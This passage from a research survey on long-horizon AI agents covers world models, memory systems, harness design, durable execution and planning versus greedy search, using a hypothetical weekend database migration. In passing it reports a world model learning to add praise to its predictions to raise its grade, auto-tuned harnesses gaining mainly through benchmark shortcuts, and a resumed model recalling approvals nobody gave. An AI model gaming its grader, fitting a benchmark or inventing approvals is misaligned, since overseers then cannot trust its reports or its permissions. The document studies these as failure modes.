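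Sun and Zhu (2026), in *MemWM*, tried to make this kind of model plan further ahead by adding ten memory slots to a small JEPA model. At each step, the model compares the current situation with a key for each slot, mixes the slots according to how well they match, and uses the mixture and the action to predict what comes next. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and samples new ones similar to them.

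On four simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, MemWM averaged a success rate of 89.9%, compared with 85.8% for the same model without the slots. DINO-WM, which uses a large ready-made image encoder, reached 89.3% with about four times as many trainable parameters as MemWM. When Sun and Zhu doubled the distance between start and goal from 25 to 50 timesteps, MemWM's success rate at moving a robot arm to a target fell only from about 90% to 88%.

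The slots help only with the right training. When Sun and Zhu removed the two training terms that keep the slots different from one another and in balanced use, the average fell to 83.5%, below that of the model with no slots. The slots hold patterns learned in training, such as approaching the block or pushing it, and don't record the current run, so a migration agent could not use them to check whether Friday's copy had finished. A planner of this kind also needs a picture of its goal, and no picture can show that a database has been migrated correctly.

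### Models that predict in text

A language world model avoids this problem because people can describe its goals, rules and states in words. In the notation of *Qwen-AgentWorld*, it predicts the next observation as

ô_{t+1} = f_θ(c, o_{≤t}, a_{≤t}).

Here c describes the environment, such as the installed software and files on a machine, and o_{≤t} and a_{≤t} are all the observations and actions so far, including the action under consideration. If the agent types a command, the model predicts the text the terminal will display.

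LeCun advises against this approach, saying in his slides that world models should not be generative, meaning that they should not try to produce every detail of the next observation. But his technical objection concerns images, sound and sensor data, and he writes in the same slides that generative prediction "works great for text". For agents that work through terminals, databases and web pages, one can therefore accept his case for planning without accepting his case against generative models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* does not call for perfect reconstruction either but, unlike him, considers attempts at reconstruction useful because they reveal what a compressed representation has lost.

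#### Simulating the options

WebDreamer, a system Gu and colleagues built in 2024, uses a language model to look ahead on the web. Many web actions, such as submitting an order, are hard to undo, so an agent cannot explore by trying them all and going back. WebDreamer lists candidate actions, drops the irrelevant ones and has a language model briefly describe what each remaining action would change. A model then scores each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several scores for each action and carries out the action with the highest average.

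With GPT-4o as its world model, WebDreamer raised success on 100 tasks on real websites from 26% to 37%, and on a second set of 104 tasks from 20.2% to 25%, a gain of five tasks. In a closed test environment, it solved 23.6% of tasks, compared with 17.6% for an agent that simply reacted and 26.2% for one that explored by taking real actions and then resetting the environment. On that environment's classified-advertisement tasks, WebDreamer took about 184 seconds per task, compared with 68 for the reactive agent and 749 for the exploring one.

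The gain seems to come from the simulation itself. When Gu and colleagues left it out and only had a model rank the candidate actions, most of the improvement disappeared. The quality of the predictions matters too. With an untrained 7-billion-parameter model as the simulator, the success rate in the closed environment was 17.2%, slightly worse than with no look-ahead. Training the same model on 3.1 million recorded web interactions raised the rate to 21.9%.

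WebDreamer worked best when it looked just one step ahead, although long tasks are supposed to need more foresight than that. At two or three steps, the language model began to simulate clicks on elements that the predicted page didn't contain, and all the rollouts started to look moderately successful. The success rates come from GPT-4o, which is an old model by now, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

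#### Checking a proposed action

To save compute, an agent can let the policy choose an action and use the world model to predict only what that action would do. This takes one prediction, while a full search might take 780. If the prediction shows a broken rule or a likely failure, the harness blocks the action or sends it back for revision. The harness can also require this check before every deletion, so that the policy can't skip it.

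A command's output may reveal very little about its effect. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file called report.txt. The terminal may print nothing, and the effect appears only when someone tries to read the file many steps later. A model can therefore predict the output correctly without predicting that the file will be gone.

Trace2Env, a system from Long and colleagues, predicts both the output of each action and its lasting changes to the environment. Its world model is an agent that consults a reference book compiled from old logs, which contains rules, recorded examples and the formats of typical replies. The agent also consults a separate record of what is true in the current session. A program checks each proposed change against the rules before adding it to the record. Long and colleagues found that actions chosen in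 this simulation remained valid in the real environment more often than actions chosen with an ordinary prompted simulator.

#### The deletion in the migration

Suppose it is Saturday evening and the orchestrator is considering three plans. It could delete the whole old customer table now. It could delete only the rows it has already moved and keep the archived accounts. Or it could run the billing tests first and then delete the moved rows.

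Predicting one step ahead is enough to rule out deleting the whole table, if the world model tracks changes to the data and not just the terminal's output. It would predict the loss of the archived accounts, which has a high guardrail cost. One step isn't enough to distinguish the other two plans, because the database looks healthy right after the smaller deletion. The rollout has to continue to Sunday to show the difference, since the agent may then need the original records to repair the misread dates.

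Suppose the conversion has probability p of containing a hidden error. If the originals are gone, reconstructing the data takes 1,000 hours of work. If they still exist, converting them again takes 5. Testing first delays the deletion by 3 hours. The expected time lost is 1,000p hours for deleting now and 3 + 5p hours for testing first, so testing is better whenever p is above about 0.3%. The decision is the same whether the world model estimates the risk at 2% or 20%, so the estimate does not have to be accurate. But the model must not treat an unlikely error as impossible, and one trained on successful deletions could easily make that mistake.

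The agent also needs to know the relevant facts. If its input doesn't mention that archived accounts share the table or that there is no backup, it cannot foresee the damage. The Qwen team similarly reports that simulation suffers without a sufficiently detailed description of the initial state. Here the agent can look up some of the missing facts instead of predicting them. For example, it can count the archived accounts in the table with a query that changes nothing.

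#### Providing a place to practise

Reinforcement learning needs an environment in which an agent can fail many thousands of times, and the Qwen team trained its world models to serve as one. They cover seven kinds of work: command lines, software engineering, web search, tool calls, web pages, Android phones and desktop computers. The team trained them on more than 10 million recorded sequences of interaction, in three stages. The models first learned to predict what environments return, then to reason before predicting, and finally practised by reinforcement learning. In the last stage, a language model compared each prediction with the true observation and graded it on format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness. For some of the data, a program checked the answer exactly.

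The model learned to add praise to its predictions, such as that the operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because this raised its grade. The team countered this with the exact checks and stricter grading. A bias towards reporting success would be an especially serious fault in a world model that has to warn an agent about a deletion.

On a test of 2,170 predictions, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.71 out of 100, up from 54.74 for the model it started from. The smaller version improved from 47.73 to 56.39. The training clearly helped, though the test grades the same five qualities that the training rewarded. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 58.25, so a good general model is already nearly as good a simulator as the specialist. Web search was hardest for every model, with a best score of 37.82, because the results depend on what is on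 the web today, which no simulator contains.

The team then had the larger model simulate 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that was not in its training. An agent that practised in them improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, simulated the environments instead, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8. Qwen3.6-Plus had scored 50.81 on the prediction test, about 8 points below the specialist model, so agents seem to learn more from simulators that predict better.

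### Why not use a real environment?

One objection is that an agent can get the right answer from a real environment or a sandbox, without any prediction. In the migration, the agent could try the deletion on a small copy of the table that includes a few archived accounts. Many databases also let a user run a deletion, inspect the result and cancel it before it becomes permanent. A full copy would be better still, because it would also be the backup that the firm lacks. When options like these exist, the agent should use them instead of a world model.

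Test copies do not exist for everything. No one can make a test copy of a supplier to see how it reacts to a cancelled order, or of the customers who keep changing their addresses during the weekend. Some systems belong to other companies. Long and colleagues designed Trace2Env for cases in which the original system is inaccessible but logs of its past behaviour are available.

The Qwen team goes further and claims that a simulator can be better than the real environment for training. Its designers can instruct it to produce rare errors, hold back part of an answer or return incomplete results, so that the agent has to practise what it does badly. To train search agents, the team had the simulator invent fictional worlds, complete with search results and web pages, so that the agent couldn't answer from memory. On a benchmark of real web searches, the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3,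 while an agent that trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the first 60 training steps.

The simulator in that comparison, unlike the live search engine, was told to withhold full answers from its search results. The agent trained in the fictional worlds therefore learned to open more pages, from 2.5 to 4 per task, while the agent trained on the live engine learned to open fewer. A program that shortened the live engine's results might have taught the same habit. Another of the team's experiments suggests that the difficulty of the practice matters more than the simulation. When a tool-calling agent practised in a simulator with no special instructions, its score on one benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5. When the simulator had instructions that introduced errors and missing results and described the environment's hidden state more fully, the score rose to 36.1.

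### Training the policy and the world model together

The Qwen team also tried using a single model both to predict and to act. It took the smaller model before any world-model training and gave it only the reinforcement learning in prediction, with no tools to call or tasks to complete. The model then did better as an agent, solving 39.6% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from 33.3%. It also improved on all six other benchmarks, including three that tested kinds of work that the prediction training didn't cover. The share of its explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

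In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting messages to the list's address. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it tried one variation after another until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the unknown address before checking the route. It added the address to the list of known recipients, and the tests passed. However, the team compared the model only with the version from before the training, so an equal amount of ordinary practice as an agent might have helped as much.

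Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, do both kinds of training at once. Their method, PaW, uses the observations that reinforcement learning collects anyway and minimises

L = L_RL + λ L_WM.

The first term improves the choice of actions, and the second trains the same parameters to predict what each action leads to. The second term's weight, λ, is 1 minus the agent's average reward as a fraction of the maximum. A group of attempts that earns a quarter of the possible reward gives λ = 0.75, and one that earns nine tenths gives 0.1, so training emphasizes prediction more when the agent is doing badly. PaW trains prediction only on the observations that follow the agent's least certain choices, on the assumption that the agent can learn the most from these.

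Much of what an environment returns is unpredictable, such as order numbers and random names. With the usual training penalty, −log p, a token to which the model gave probability p influences the parameter update with a strength of 1 − p. A random order number with p = 0.01 therefore has a strength of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. PaW uses the penalty 1 − p instead, which makes the strength p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the order number. PaW also ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently.

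PaW improved average results on all three types of task tested. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on simulated household tasks rose from 70.0% to 77.9% with one standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 87.6% to 90.4% with a stronger one. On a simulated shopping site, success rose from 60.6% to 68.6% with the first algorithm and from 66.2% to 75.3% with the second. The gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose best household result rose from 90.8% to 91.8%.

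After training, an agent made with PaW has no separate world model. It simulates no rollouts and takes no more compute to run than any other policy. PaW is good evidence that agents benefit from learning to predict, but this supports people who credit the trained model at least as much as it supports LeCun. To support his view, evidence would have to show that an agent that already predicts well makes better decisions when it also simulates its options.

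## The view that memory and the surrounding software do most of the work

The first two views look for foresight in the trained model or in a simulator beside it. People who credit the harness, the software that assembles the prompt, start from the fact that a language model's only information about the current task is its prompt. Even an orchestrator that could predict exactly what a deletion will do can't choose well if nothing in its prompt records whether the billing tests have passed. Everything relevant to a task of a few steps fits in the prompt, but most of what is relevant to a task of several days doesn't, so success depends increasingly on the software that selects the prompt's contents and restarts the model after a failure.

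*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) turns this into a testable claim, the Binding Constraint Thesis. It splits the variation in benchmark scores into three parts:

Var(score) = Var(models) + Var(harnesses) + Var(interaction).

The first part is how much average scores differ between models, and the second is how much they differ between harnesses. The third is how much particular pairings of model and harness do better or worse than expected from those averages. According to the thesis, the second and third parts together are larger than the first when models of similar strength attempt long tasks.

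Du reports that on a benchmark whose tasks build on one another across several sessions, an agent with active memory completed over 80% of tasks, while one that relied only on a long context window completed about 45%. Du concludes that whether an agent has memory often matters more than which model it uses. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from a change to its harness, the software around the model.

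### Writing, managing and reading

Du writes the loop of reading, acting and updating memory as two equations:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t).

M_t is everything in memory at step t. The function R reads from it, and the policy π chooses an action from the latest input x_t, what R returns, and the goal g_t. The function U then updates the memory using the action, the resulting observation o_t and any reward r_t. The agent uses only the part of its history that R returns, whereas an ideal agent would use all of it.

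In the migration, the first sub-agent might write on Friday that it has copied the customer table. When a customer changes address on Saturday, that note becomes misleading, and U should mark the row as out of date. The second sub-agent should then read the corrected note before testing the billing program. The agent can fail by never writing the note, not correcting it or not finding it, and each failure needs a different repair.

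Chen and colleagues distinguish three places where an agent can keep information: the context window, an external store and the model's weights.

### The context window

Text in the context window keeps its exact wording, and the model can use it without searching for it. But space is limited, and models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information near either end. Having the harness remove text may therefore help even before the window is full.

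The simplest method keeps the most recent exchanges and drops the rest. Compaction keeps a summary of the older ones, but may lose rare details such as safety rules. ACON, one of the systems that Chen and colleagues survey, tries to reduce this loss by fitting the compression to what later steps will need. Anthropic's context editing removes outdated tool results and is used with files that hold the important information. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that the two together cut token use by 84% in the company's own test, a web search of 100 rounds.

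Context folding removes the steps of a sub-task from the context once the agent has finished it. Suppose the second sub-agent repairs a failing billing test in 60 steps of 500 tokens each. The harness can replace those 30,000 tokens with a 100-token note that describes the change and records that the test now passes. After 20 such repairs, the context holds 2,000 tokens of notes instead of 600,000 tokens of steps. Folding works well if later steps need only the result. If one repair also changed how the program rounds tax, and the note leaves that out, the agent may spend hours looking for the cause of a wrong invoice. Another system, Git Context Controller, saves versions of the context the way programmers save versions of their code, with branches that the agent can later merge.

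### External memory

An external store can hold far more than any context window, but the agent has to find the information it needs. Two designs from 2023 influenced most later ones.

MemGPT borrows an idea from operating systems, which let a program use more memory than the computer physically has by moving data between fast memory and disk. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and adds two stores outside it, a searchable database of past messages and an archive indexed by meaning. The model itself moves information by calling tools, such as one that adds a fact to the part of memory that stays in the prompt and one that searches the archive. A computer automatically detects when a program needs data that is still on disk, but a language model gets no such signal when it needs a fact outside its context window, so it has to infer that something is missing before it will search.

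Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters, left the choice to a formula. Each character recorded its observations in a list with timestamps, and the harness retrieved the entries with the highest scores for

score = w₁ · recency + w₂ · importance + w₃ · relevance.

Recency gives more weight to newer entries, importance reflects how much an entry matters in general, and relevance measures how close its meaning is to the current situation. The characters also occasionally drew broader conclusions from their observations and stored them. Du reports that when the researchers removed this step, the characters fell into repetitive behaviour within 48 simulated hours.

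Suppose it is 6 p.m. on Sunday and the first sub-agent is about to convert the dates in the payment table. Its memory holds three notes. For simplicity, the formula's three weights are all 1, each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and recency halves every 24 hours.

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m.: old records put the day before the month | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.85 |
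| Saturday, 6 p.m.: finished converting dates in the order table | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Sunday, 5 p.m.: payment table copied without errors | 0.97 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.57 |

If there is room for only one note, the harness retrieves Friday's warning, which is the one the agent needs. A search by relevance alone would have returned Saturday's note, and a search by recency alone would have returned Sunday's. But the result depends heavily on the warning's importance rating. If the warning had been rated 0.6 instead of 0.9, it would have scored 1.55 and come last.

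Scores of this kind work poorly for exact questions, such as which tables still need copying. A search by meaning might return three of the four relevant notes. An ordinary database would return all four, but someone has to choose its columns beforehand. Graphs are useful when the connections matter. In A-MEM, for instance, notes link to one another, so a search can follow the links. The wording of the search also matters. As Du points out, the question "Why did that crash?" may not resemble the crash log that contains the answer, so some systems have a model rewrite the question first.

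External memory can keep full records indefinitely, and people can inspect, correct and delete them. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates it the strongest kind of memory for tracing where information came from and for removing it. Its weakness is retrieval, which can miss what the agent needs or return outdated information.

### The model's weights

Information in the weights takes up no space in the prompt and needs no search. Storing information this way suits general habits, such as converting a small batch first, but not the details of a particular run, such as which tables have been copied, because retraining the model to store them would be impractical. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because the information is difficult to find in the network and removing it may require more training. Han and colleagues rate this the weakest kind of memory for auditing and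 deletion.

This view overlaps with the first one when memory is stored in the weights, because an agent whose weights encode lessons from earlier migrations is simply a better-trained model.

### Learned control and skill libraries

Early systems either followed a fixed rule for what to remember, such as summarising after every n turns, or gave the model instructions in its prompt for using its memory tools. Agentic Memory, from 2026, instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information. The trained model learned, for example, to summarise before its context was full. MemPO, another recent system, trains a policy to keep information that later proves useful. Training a model to manage memory takes a lot of compute, and it brings back the problem of credit assignment, since a note is useful only if a later step uses it. It also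 means that good memory depends partly on the model's training.

Skill libraries store ways of doing things. They are modeled on Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent that saved each working program with a description and combined saved programs to do new tasks. According to Du, it progressed through the game's technologies 15.3 times faster than earlier agents. The migration agent could likewise save a tested date converter for its next job. Chen and colleagues describe newer systems that develop skills by trial and error on unfamiliar software, and others that gradually move frequently used skills from the library into the model's weights.

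*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes agent memory as developing from storing histories, to correcting them, to extracting general lessons from many of them. The last stage is the most useful and the most prone to error, because the agent must judge correctly which attempts succeeded. If it saved Friday's faulty date converter as a success, it would misread the dates in every later migration too.

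### AgenticSTS

Researchers can rarely tell which part of a memory system is helping. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness for testing this. Its agent plays Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player builds a deck, chooses a route and fights a series of battles. An early choice can decide a much later battle. Human players win 16% of games at the lowest difficulty. In a public benchmark, none of the five model configurations tested won a game.

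The harness never sends the model a growing history. For every decision, it builds a new message from five layers:

1. fixed instructions
2. a description of the current type of situation and the legal actions
3. the relevant game rules, such as what a card does
4. summaries of earlier games
5. skills, which are pieces of strategic advice that appear when the situation matches their trigger.

A short strategic note also carries over from one decision to the next. The message stays at about 5,000 tokens however long the game lasts. Cheng and colleagues ran ten games in each of five conditions with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

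| Condition | Wins in 10 games | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no skills or summaries | 3 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no skills or summaries | 4 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt, handwritten skills | 6 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt, skills made from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, handwritten skills and summaries | 6 | 82.1 |

In the headline comparison, the skill library doubled the wins from 3 to 6, but ten games per condition are too few to rule out chance. If the two conditions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. The 3-win condition also used a different prompt, so the fairer comparison is between 4 wins and 6. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 66% of the time. Reliably detecting a true rise in win rate from 40% to 60% would take roughly 100 games per condition.

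The summaries of earlier games added nothing at this difficulty. In a separate test, agents moved up a level after each win. Those that could update their summaries and skills between games got as far as attempting levels 6 to 8, while those that couldn't stopped at levels 2 to 4.

Another experiment counts against the harness view. Cheng and colleagues gave the skills and summaries derived from Gemini's games to two other models. Qwen 3.6 27B's mean score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither won any of its five games, with or without the memory. Gemini scored 70.4 without skills or summaries, so in this harness the choice of model mattered far more than the contents of memory.

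Cheng and colleagues also ran two public agents that resend their whole history at every decision. Both used Gemini and lost all five of their games, and in one case the prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens. These results seem to favour short, rebuilt prompts, but the agents differed from AgenticSTS in other ways. One often attempted invalid actions, and both called the model for every action, while AgenticSTS left many routine decisions to fixed rules or a faster model. Nobody has yet tested a growing history inside the AgenticSTS harness, which would settle whether short, rebuilt prompts work better.

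### Durable execution

Over several days, a process is likely to crash or a connection to fail, and better planning by the model can't recover unsaved work. The standard remedy is durable execution, which relies on a record of completed steps, much like the log in Anthropic's service. As *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains, the program runs again after a failure, but it reuses the recorded results of completed steps until it reaches the point where it stopped.

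Abnormal's *Agent Reliability Is a Distributed Systems Problem* describes what happens without such a record. The company's agents investigate suspicious emails, and its older system treated each investigation as a single job, so one that failed after several steps had to start again from the beginning. This was tolerable while investigations were short. Repeating steps can also do harm. tianpan.co's *Durable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund at its seventh step, crashes, restarts and issues the refund again. The record should include the model's replies, since the model might choose differently the second time.

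The harness will still repeat the refund if it crashes after the refund goes through but before it records the result. A common protection is to attach a unique identifier to each request so that the payment service can recognise and ignore repeats. An action is called idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once, as when setting a customer's balance in the new database to £50. Adding £50 to the balance is not idempotent, because each repeat increases it again.

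Durable execution also lets an agent wait for long periods without running. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes a service in which an idle agent saves its state and uses no computing power until a message or an alarm wakes it. The agent loses anything it held only in working memory. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 run at any moment. Cloudflare's *Build a Durable AI Agent* shows how a run can pause for days until a person approves the next step.

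The harness should store such an approval explicitly. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, warn that a model that resumes after three days with only a long chat history often "remembers" approvals nobody gave. In the migration, the harness could block the deletion until a manager has filled in a separate approval field. But durable execution preserves results without checking them, so a restarted run would restore the misread dates too.

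### The same model in different harnesses

Long tasks need a harness, but a better harness won't necessarily make an agent much better. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) points out that extra guidance, extra computation, restrictions and chances to repair mistakes can each change the success rate. A fair comparison has to use the same model and track these differences.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one of the broadest comparisons, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. The gap was 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose, partly because of tool problems in Goose.

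Yao and colleagues' scores provide a check on the Binding Constraint Thesis. Eight of the models had similar averages, between 65.8 and 70.7. Differences among these eight account for only about 31% of the variance, and the harnesses and interactions account for the other 69%, as the thesis predicts. Some of that 69% must be chance, because each combination was run only once per task. Adding a single weaker model, Gemma-4-31B, raises the models' share to about 71%. The thesis therefore depends heavily on its condition that the models be of similar strength, because almost anything else will then account for most of the remaining variation.

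METR (2026), which measures the time horizons of AI agents, tested whether a more elaborate harness lengthens them. It compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI developed for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple loop in 50.7% of repeated resamples of the results, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's harness in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the recent gain in real-world capability to Claude Code and Codex. METR's result is evidence against this for unsupervised work, but people mostly use the two products interactively, which METR's tasks don't test.

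*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a larger effect on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in a simple loop. That figure excludes runs disrupted by a software fault, and the difference falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had different tools, so the difference can't be attributed to the extra planning alone. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points.

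It is unclear whether better models depend less on their harness. In Harness-Bench, stronger models' performance varied less between harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports the same pattern in repairs to real software, where published results range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Starace expected the same pattern but found that, on the harder questions, Opus gained more from structure than the smaller Claude models did.

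A harness can also matter a lot without changing the score much. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses and found that success differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks and found that the best of three attempts was nearly the same in every harness. The harness mainly affected how consistent the attempts were. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a harness may change which tasks an agent solves without making it better overall.

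These comparisons suggest that a bad harness can ruin a good model's performance, but that replacing one competent harness with another usually adds little. For the eight similar models in Harness-Bench, six of the seven harnesses had average scores within 1.5 points of each other. However, agents in that benchmark averaged only about 16 model calls per task, so memory and crash recovery were hardly used. The case for the harness is strongest for runs that last for days, which none of these comparisons covers.

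### Gains that disappear on new tasks

Developers can also have an AI system improve a harness automatically, by rewriting its prompts and code until the score on a set of tasks rises. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined where the gains come from. They split the total gain into

ΔS = O + T + G.

O is how much the score falls when shortcuts that work only on that benchmark are disabled. T is the gain from giving the original harness the same extra computation. G is what remains, and is an upper limit on the improvement that could carry over to other tasks.

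In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%, leaving at most about a third for other causes. On a set of simulated household tasks, the new harness for a very small model succeeded every time. It had become a 503-line program with a built-in list of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, and it never called the model. It could do without the model only because it had been fitted to this one benchmark. On real programming tasks, shortcuts and extra computation explained less than half of the gain, but two of the improved programming harnesses did worse than the originals on tasks they had not been tuned on.

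A harness that does too much can also distort comparisons between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that when the harness performs every critical step, the scores no longer show differences between models. Two models may therefore score the same only because the harness did the difficult steps for them.

### When more structure makes an agent worse

Extra structure can keep an agent committed to a decision it should abandon. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and discovered only at the last step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suspects the model was reluctant to undo items it had already ticked off its list. Chen and colleagues also report that dividing a task more finely can hurt, because the guidance for each step may no longer fit the step.

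*Argus* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system with several agents. A planner required a certain kind of solution, based on the information it had at the time. The reviewer could reject individual attempts but couldn't change the requirement, so later agents had to follow it even though they had more information. The paper recommends keeping only prohibitions and limits on authority and irreversible actions fixed, and letting any agent with contrary evidence reopen a technical choice. In the migration, the rule about archived accounts would stay fixed all weekend, but a sub-agent that found a better way to convert the dates could change the plan.

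## Does explicit look-ahead lead to better decisions?

The migration agent has less information when it writes a plan on Friday evening than at any later point in the weekend. Its developers therefore have to decide how much it should plan in advance, how often it should revise the plan, and whether it should simulate its options before choosing. The agent can mostly decide as it goes if training gives its policy enough foresight, but if LeCun is right, an agent that works this way will make mistakes that a simulation would have revealed. Researchers have tested both expectations, mostly on tasks much shorter than a migration.

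### Whole plans and step-by-step decisions

Most agents that use tools decide one step at a time, because any observation may change what they should do next. This uses many tokens, because each step resends the whole prompt, whereas an agent with a complete plan can run several tools without calling the model in between.

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra calls improve accuracy. They gave four models questions that required several lookups in a database or in Wikipedia, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. In one condition, the model chose each tool call after seeing the previous result. In the other, it planned all the calls at the start and revised the remaining ones only when a call failed.

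Full plans were about as accurate as working step by step in most cases, and typically used a third to half as many tokens. The difference was larger when the tools had long descriptions. On one set of questions with such tools, GPT-5-mini was right 90.1% of the time with full plans and 91.2% step by step, but it used about 21,000 input tokens per question with full plans and 97,000 step by step.

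There were exceptions in both directions. On another set, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.5% with full plans and only 69.1% step by step, apparently because it repeated calls. Working step by step, it made the same call with the same arguments more than once on 29.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% when it planned ahead. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan pushes a model to change its approach. Qwen3-235B did better step by step on bundles of Wikipedia questions, scoring 61.5% compared with 51.7% with full plans.

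A bad plan in these tasks wastes tokens but does no damage, because a lookup changes nothing. The agent also replanned only when a tool returned no valid result. In the migration, a misread date is a valid result, so an agent following this rule could convert every record before it reconsidered its plan. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks and think that step-by-step decisions may still be better for exploration.

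On the web, a plan often depends on facts that the agent learns along the way. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits a web agent into a planner and an executor, both based on Llama 3.3 70B. For example, if a user wants to follow the top contributor to a software project, the planner lists the main stages and the executor turns them into clicks. The researchers tested many versions on 165 tasks.

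An executor with web training and no planner completed 36.4% of the tasks. Adding an untrained planner cut this to 17.2%, because its plans didn't fit the websites and misled the executor. To train the planner, Erdogan and colleagues had a language model study successful runs and write a plan that would have led to each one. Training on these plans and 15,000 more generated in the same style raised success to 42.4%. With extra training runs for the executor as well, success was 43.6%.

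Revising the plan after every action raised the success rate to 53.9%, and having the planner and executor reason before answering raised it to 57.6%. The revised plan also served as a simple memory, since it could include the contributor's name once the agent had found it. Part of the ten-point gain from replanning may come from the extra examples used to train the planner. Replanning after every action is also slow, and Erdogan and colleagues suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

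A written plan thus helps if its author knows how the environment behaves, but can otherwise be worse than no plan. Neither experiment tested search, on which there is much less research. Of the 182 papers on planning in the survey by Chen and colleagues, 162 are mainly about dividing up tasks, 9 about search and 11 about world models.

### Good first steps with bad consequences

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a theoretical case for search in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They describe step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which scores each available action by how good it looks now and takes the highest-scoring one. A greedy policy can make a sensible choice at every step and still end up with no good options.

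Suppose the migration agent scores each action by how much progress it makes. On Friday evening, it could convert many records at once, but that would spread the misread dates, and it would spend most of the next step on repairs. If it tried a hundred records first, it would find the mistake and could then convert everything correctly.

| First action | Score now | Best score at the next step | Total |
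|---|---|---|---|
| Convert all the records | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Convert only the largest table | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Convert 100 records and run the billing program | 3 | 10 | 13 |

A greedy agent converts all the records and loses 5 points. Beam search, which develops several partial plans at once and drops the lowest-scoring ones, may not help. If it keeps two plans, it drops the trial of 100 records before the benefit appears. An agent that looks one step further finds the best plan. If the 10 in the table were 1,000, the greedy agent and the beam search would still make the same choice, so there is no limit to how much they can lose.

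Wang and colleagues prove general versions of these points. For any number of plans a beam search keeps, there is an environment in which it discards the best plan at the first step. There are also environments in which no greedy policy gets any reward, but looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan.

Wang and colleagues compared FLARE, their own search method, with greedy choice, beam search and a simple look-ahead. They used questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. Each question came with a part of the network that was certain to contain a path to the answer, so the agent could simulate its moves exactly. Some links were traps, which scored well at first but led away from the answer.

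| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simple look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The first step mattered most. When the researchers forced the agent to begin with a correct link, all the methods they compared did about equally well, and when they forced it into a trap, all of them failed.

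FLARE simulates sequences of up to three actions and has a language model compare the outcomes. It credits each outcome to the actions that led to it, takes the best first action and then plans again. To decide which action to simulate next, it picks the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √( log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) ).

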